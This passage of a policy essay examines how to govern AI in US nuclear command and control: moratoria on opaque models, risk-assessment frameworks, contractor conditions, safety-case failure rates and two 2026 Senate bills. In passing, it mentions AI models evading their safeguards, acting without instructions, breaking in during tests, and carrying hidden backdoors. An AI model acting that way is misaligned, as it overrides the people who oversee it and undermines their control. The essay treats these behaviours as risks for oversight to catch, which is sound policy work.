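Other proposals restrict which tasks AI may do, or which kinds of AI may do them, regardless of who supplies it. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop for 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) recommends barring AI from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority.

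It also recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with alternatives that do not use AI. Supporters of AI in early warning often promise the president more time to decide, but a change of doctrine might give more. A president whose policy was to wait for proof of a nuclear explosion before retaliating would not have to decide while the missile was in flight, though the policy would work only if enough of the leadership and the nuclear forces could survive the attack. Such comparisons would also make it harder for vendors to sell the military products it does not need.

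A moratorium on opaque models would be stricter. A model is opaque if even its developers cannot explain how it got from a given input to its conclusion. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "black box" problem. Under a moratorium, the military would keep such models out of NC3 until researchers could explain their outputs well enough. Older software that follows written rules could stay, because engineers can read the rules. According to the workshop report, such software already combines early-warning data.

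The main argument against a moratorium is that an opaque model can still be reliable. It might raise fewer false alarms than the rules it replaced, in which case a moratorium would make warning less safe. Supporters can cite Paul Scharre's point that nobody has data from a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to using AI to judge an enemy's intentions but a weak one to using it to recognise rockets, so a moratorium limited to interpretation and advice would be easier to defend than one covering all of NC3. It would also need a named authority to decide when the evidence was good enough to lift it.

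The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* would let officials judge each system separately. The proposed framework has three main tests:

- How often does the model invent information when it works with realistic data, including secret data?
- Do operators trust it too much, especially when they are tired, distracted or under pressure?
- How do the model and its operators perform when testers attack the system?

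Strategic Command, the NNSA and three Pentagon offices would write the framework, based on a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. The AI office and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the committee of senior officials that coordinates nuclear modernisation.

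The second test deals with automation bias, which a test of the model alone would miss. But the framework sets no pass mark and gives no one a veto. Strategic Command would also help assess systems it wants to use, so an outside body should make the final decision.

Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that nuclear-armed states could tell one another which features of AI they find destabilising, and that allies could develop a common way to assess the risks. States could also agree on standards for testing and regular review. Such principles need practical rules to support them, such as laws, technical codes and export controls. Because nuclear systems are so secret, the SIPRI team expects much of this work to happen within each country, including in governments' dealings with the companies they hire. The team therefore assumes that companies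 will take part.

### Conditions for companies

The table lists six conditions that a government could impose on a company working on nuclear decision systems. Each could build on an existing rule.

| Condition | What it would require | Existing rule to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | People with no stake in the sale test the model on the nuclear task | The assessment method that section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires |
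| Nuclear-grade certification | The software meets a fixed failure rate for each task | MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The supplier does not help to decide whether its product is needed or good enough | Federal procurement rules on contractors' conflicts of interest |
| Staff vetting | Everyone who can alter the model passes security checks | Security clearances and the nuclear forces' personnel reliability programmes |
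| Government custody of weights | The government holds a working copy and may keep using it | Trump's June 2026 memorandum on vendors' control of AI |
| Incident reporting | The supplier quickly reports theft, tampering and strange behaviour | The rule that defence contractors report cyber incidents within 72 hours |

Testing and certification would be the hardest to get right. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies' own safety tests fall well short of defence practice. Engineers normally assess a system for one purpose in one setting, as aviation authorities do when they certify a particular aircraft design. AI developers often test general abilities, such as solving puzzles, and the results are a poor guide to how a model would handle a missile warning.

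The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Safety engineers can express "safe enough" as a number, using a scale of four integrity levels. A level 1 system may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and a level 4 system between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent.

A model that errs 1 per cent of the time would be on the border between levels 1 and 2. Three such models voting independently would reach level 3, but they would fall to level 2 if a tenth of their errors had a common cause. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system met even the looser limit of level 4, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. They might manage that for recognising rockets but not for judging intentions, so a strict certifier would have to refuse the model for that second task.

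Someone also has to set the permitted failure rate. Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. On that view, Congress or a body answerable to it should set the rate, rather than OpenAI or Strategic Command.

Conflict-of-interest rules would need to be extended as well as enforced, because they would not automatically cover the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements. Each agreement would have to include the rules expressly.

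Staff vetting has a more basic weakness. Shaw and colleagues point out that traditional checks look for people who are already disloyal or open to blackmail, but an enemy can now use personal data to find a suitable engineer and manipulate them long after the check. An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance to AI contractors on disloyal staff and espionage, but following it would be voluntary. Vetting also cannot screen the strangers who wrote a commercial model's training data, so it does not answer Khlaaf's main objection.

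If the government held a copy of a model's weights, it could keep the model running after the supplier withdrew or went bankrupt, and test it for as long as it wanted. Having a copy would not reveal a hidden backdoor, however. Developers may object that the weights are their most valuable property and that every extra copy could be stolen, but OpenAI has already accepted that risk by letting Los Alamos run one of its models on a classified supercomputer.

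### Two Senate bills

Two bills from 2026 would turn some of these conditions into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. Its definition of "high-consequence" AI includes uses related to NC3. Before the Pentagon could put a high-consequence system into service, an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and that operators had a fallback if it failed.

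Unlike Biden's rule on informing the president, the bill also requires that the human in the loop have training, the practical ability to override the system, and enough information to understand the basis of its advice. The last requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so an opaque model could pass because nobody can explain it, even though that opacity is the reason for a moratorium.

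In October, Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

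Both bills would give a company 72 hours to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a significant vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. Before relying on a model, the Pentagon would want to know about behaviour such as the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during tests.

For nuclear systems, the duty to report should depend on the task the AI performs. The October bill's contract-value threshold makes sense for general-purpose AI but not for nuclear work. A small firm with a $20 million contract for missile-warning software would fall below it, although its product could do more harm than a chatbot for office staff. The June bill has no minimum contract value, but its reporting rules cover only large models that the defense secretary designates.

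The military also needs to report a model's errors to its developer. If a model on a classified network mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, the officers on duty will know, but the developer may not. The military would have to tell the developer, or cleared engineers acting for it, before anyone could correct the model.

### Would the conditions hold?

Critics of conditional participation doubt that officials would enforce the conditions against a product they badly want. Khlaaf and West cite the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Waivers could weaken the conditions further, and a company that had become hard to replace could bargain for exceptions.

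A government laboratory would create some of the same pressure, since officials could want its model just as much and might be even more reluctant to reject their colleagues' work. Writing the conditions into law would help more than changing who builds the model. The law could give the testers a budget that the buying office does not control, and forbid waivers of the failure-rate limit for systems that inform a president about a nuclear attack. If no company's model met that limit, officers would keep doing the task without one.
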